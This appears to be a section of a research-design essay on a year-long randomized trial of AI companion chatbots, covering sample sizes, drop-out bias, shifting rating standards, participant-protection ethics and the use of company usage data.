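Zhao and colleagues' results give a reason to study long-term use. When people gave up AI, those with the oldest ChatGPT accounts became less lonely than newer users, while the time people normally spent on it each day made no difference. The researchers suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But early adopters differ from later ones in other ways, so only a long trial could test this properly.

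After twelve months, a randomly chosen half of each AI group would lose their companion, and the other half would keep it for another six months. If the trait change disappears in those who lose the AI, it depended on continued contact. If it remains six months later, it has at least outlasted the relationship. Loneliness could rise sharply at first because people miss their chatbot, so a survey in the first week after withdrawal can't show how they will feel in the long run. Some effects may take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had gone two weeks without AI felt more competent and independent than the control group two weeks after the trial ended, but not when it ended.

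### How many people a trial would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need approximately this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For d = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group.

Starting scores reduce this number a great deal. Most of the differences between people at the end of the year were there at the beginning, and an analysis that adjusts for them has much less variation left to deal with. If scores before and after correlate at r = .8, the required number shrinks by a factor of 1 − r²:

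1,570 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 565

If 20% of participants drop out, researchers must recruit more people to end up with 565:

565 / 0.8 ≈ 706

The table repeats the calculation for other effect sizes.

| Difference between two groups (d) | Without starting scores | With starting scores (r = .8) | Recruited, if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4,361 | 1,570 | 1,962 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 | 706 |
| 0.12 | 1,090 | 392 | 491 |
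| 0.20 | 392 | 141 | 177 |

A small effect is easier to detect if the study gives two groups AIs with opposite profiles. The forecast effect on traits after one year was d = 0.06 compared with having no companion. If one AI raises a trait by 0.06 and the other lowers it by 0.06, the groups end up 0.12 apart, and each group needs 491 recruits instead of 1,962.

A correlation of .8 between starting and final scores is optimistic for a single questionnaire, but asking the questions twice at the start and averaging the scores helps. If any two rounds of answers correlate at .75, the average will correlate with the final score at about .80.

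People who stop chatting are a bigger problem. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had given up Character.AI, although they had all chosen it for themselves. If a quarter of the participants in a trial quit so early that the AI has no effect on them, a true difference of 0.10 between the groups shrinks to 0.075. The number of recruits then rises from 706 per group to

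706 / 0.75² ≈ 1,255

A trial with four groups of that size would need about 5,000 people. This is feasible, since the French trial had more than 12,000, but existing trials were designed to detect much larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both chose their sample sizes to detect d = 0.3.

### Testing whether users become more alike

The simplest test is to compare the standard deviation of trait scores at the end of the year between one AI's users and the no-chat group. The spread can also shrink because people answer more consistently, but this should affect both groups equally.

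Researchers could also measure the distance between every pair of users, as Li and colleagues did. Since the pairs aren't independent, researchers should resample users rather than pairs.

A computer draws 565 names at random from a group of 565, putting each name back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the average distance between the people drawn, leaving out pairs that match a person with themselves. It does this several thousand times for each group, and the variation in the results shows how much the averages depend on who happened to take part. Because the computer draws people rather than pairs, anyone with an unusual personality enters or leaves the calculation along with all of their pairs.

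Even a large trial could miss a modest loss of variety among users. With 565 people in each group and no adjustment for starting scores, researchers could reliably detect a fall of about 11% or more in the standard deviation of users' scores. If each user moved 8% of the way towards the AI, the standard deviation would fall by 8%, and the trial would probably miss it.

### How drop-out and changed standards can mislead

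Only 37% of Zhang and colleagues' participants returned after a year. Most of the others had left the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

Drop-out like this can be mistaken for change in users. In Zhang and colleagues' surveys, average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. If the first average includes people who later left, much of this fall may not reflect change in individuals. Judging by how strongly well-being predicted returning, those who came back probably started about 0.2 standard deviations below the whole sample's average. The researchers adjusted their main analyses for drop-out, but no adjustment can fully correct for unmeasured reasons for leaving.

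In a trial that compares two AIs, different kinds of people may drop out of each group. Outgoing people might tire of a quiet AI and leave, making its remaining users look more reserved even if nobody had changed. Comparing each person's score with their own starting score corrects for this, but not for people leaving because they are changing. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who have stopped chatting, pay all groups equally and collect several contact details for each participant.

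Participants may also start to use the rating scale differently. Suppose Nora has spent a year talking to an extremely talkative AI. She used to rate her own talkativeness 4 out of 5, but now gives herself a 3 because she compares herself with the AI. Her behaviour hasn't changed, but her lower score makes it look as if she has become less like the AI. The same change in how she rates herself could hide real convergence if she had become more talkative.

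Ratings by friends and records of behaviour would help to show whether participants have changed or only the standard they use to rate themselves. Researchers could also ask participants to rate a short description of an invented person at the start and end of a year-long study. If a participant gives the same description a lower score for talkativeness the second time, their standard has probably changed.

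### The ethics of assigning a companion

A harsh AI would be a strong test of convergence, because users who came to describe themselves as colder couldn't just be flattering themselves. But talking every day for a year to a contemptuous companion could hurt people, and a clingy one that complained whenever they went out could keep them from their friends. It would be hard to justify exposing people to either for so long just to measure a change as small as d = 0.1.

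Researchers can learn much the same from AI companions with personalities that people would accept in a friend, such as talkative or quiet, as from harsh or clingy ones. They could test harsher behaviour in a single conversation and explain it to participants straight afterwards. Clingy behaviour is harder to study briefly because the possible harm comes from a bond that takes time to form.

There is a persuasive argument for testing companion personalities that are already on the market, even if they might harm some participants. Companies already offer millions of people companions with all kinds of personalities, and nobody measures the results, so a careful trial could expose a few hundred people to a risk in order to protect many more. This argument doesn't justify making a companion crueller than anything people would choose.

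Participants need to know that the AI's personality may affect their mood, their relationships and how they see themselves. Researchers don't have to tell them which personality their AI has or what change is expected until the end, because knowing this could influence their answers. Akbulut and colleagues explained everything at the end, even to people who had left early, and let participants have their data deleted. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, they found that the model sometimes heightened the emotional tone of a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

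It is less clear whether vulnerable people should take part. Stanford HAI describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social ties turn to a companion and then see even less of others. Excluding vulnerable people would make the trial safer, but researchers would learn less about those who may be most affected. Researchers could include lonely people but exclude those with current suicidal thoughts or a history of psychosis, and have clinicians available throughout.

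Serious illness may occur even if the AIs are harmless. At the rate of 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, two AI groups of 706 would expect

1,412 × 25 / 100,000 ≈ 0.35 episodes

That means roughly a 30% chance of at least one case. An independent safety board should therefore decide in advance how it would respond to a single case and how large a rise in loneliness or depression would lead it to stop the trial.

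Taking the AI away after a year could also harm any participants who have grown attached to it. Researchers should tell participants the end date from the start, and could offer them a copy of their conversations and someone to talk to.

### What company usage data could add

AI companies have records of when and for how long people chatted, what the AI replied, and which version of the model they used. These records are more reliable than people's own accounts. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the reduction in use that participants reported didn't show up clearly in the ChatGPT records.

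Companies can also run very large experiments. If a company gave two slightly different personalities to a million users each, it could detect a difference of

d = √(2 × 2.8² / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.004

Chat logs alone can't show whether someone's personality has changed. A user who writes more cheerfully to a cheerful chatbot may only be matching its tone, and the company that runs the chatbot can't see how that person behaves elsewhere. It also loses track of anyone who switches to a competitor. To study traits, it would have to send users questionnaires, and those who answered might like the product more than most users do.

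The most useful arrangement would combine data from an independent trial with the company's usage records. Participants could agree to share their records, and the company could tell researchers about every change to the model. To protect privacy, software could sort the conversations by type so that nobody had to read them. The researchers would need the right to publish results that the company didn't like.
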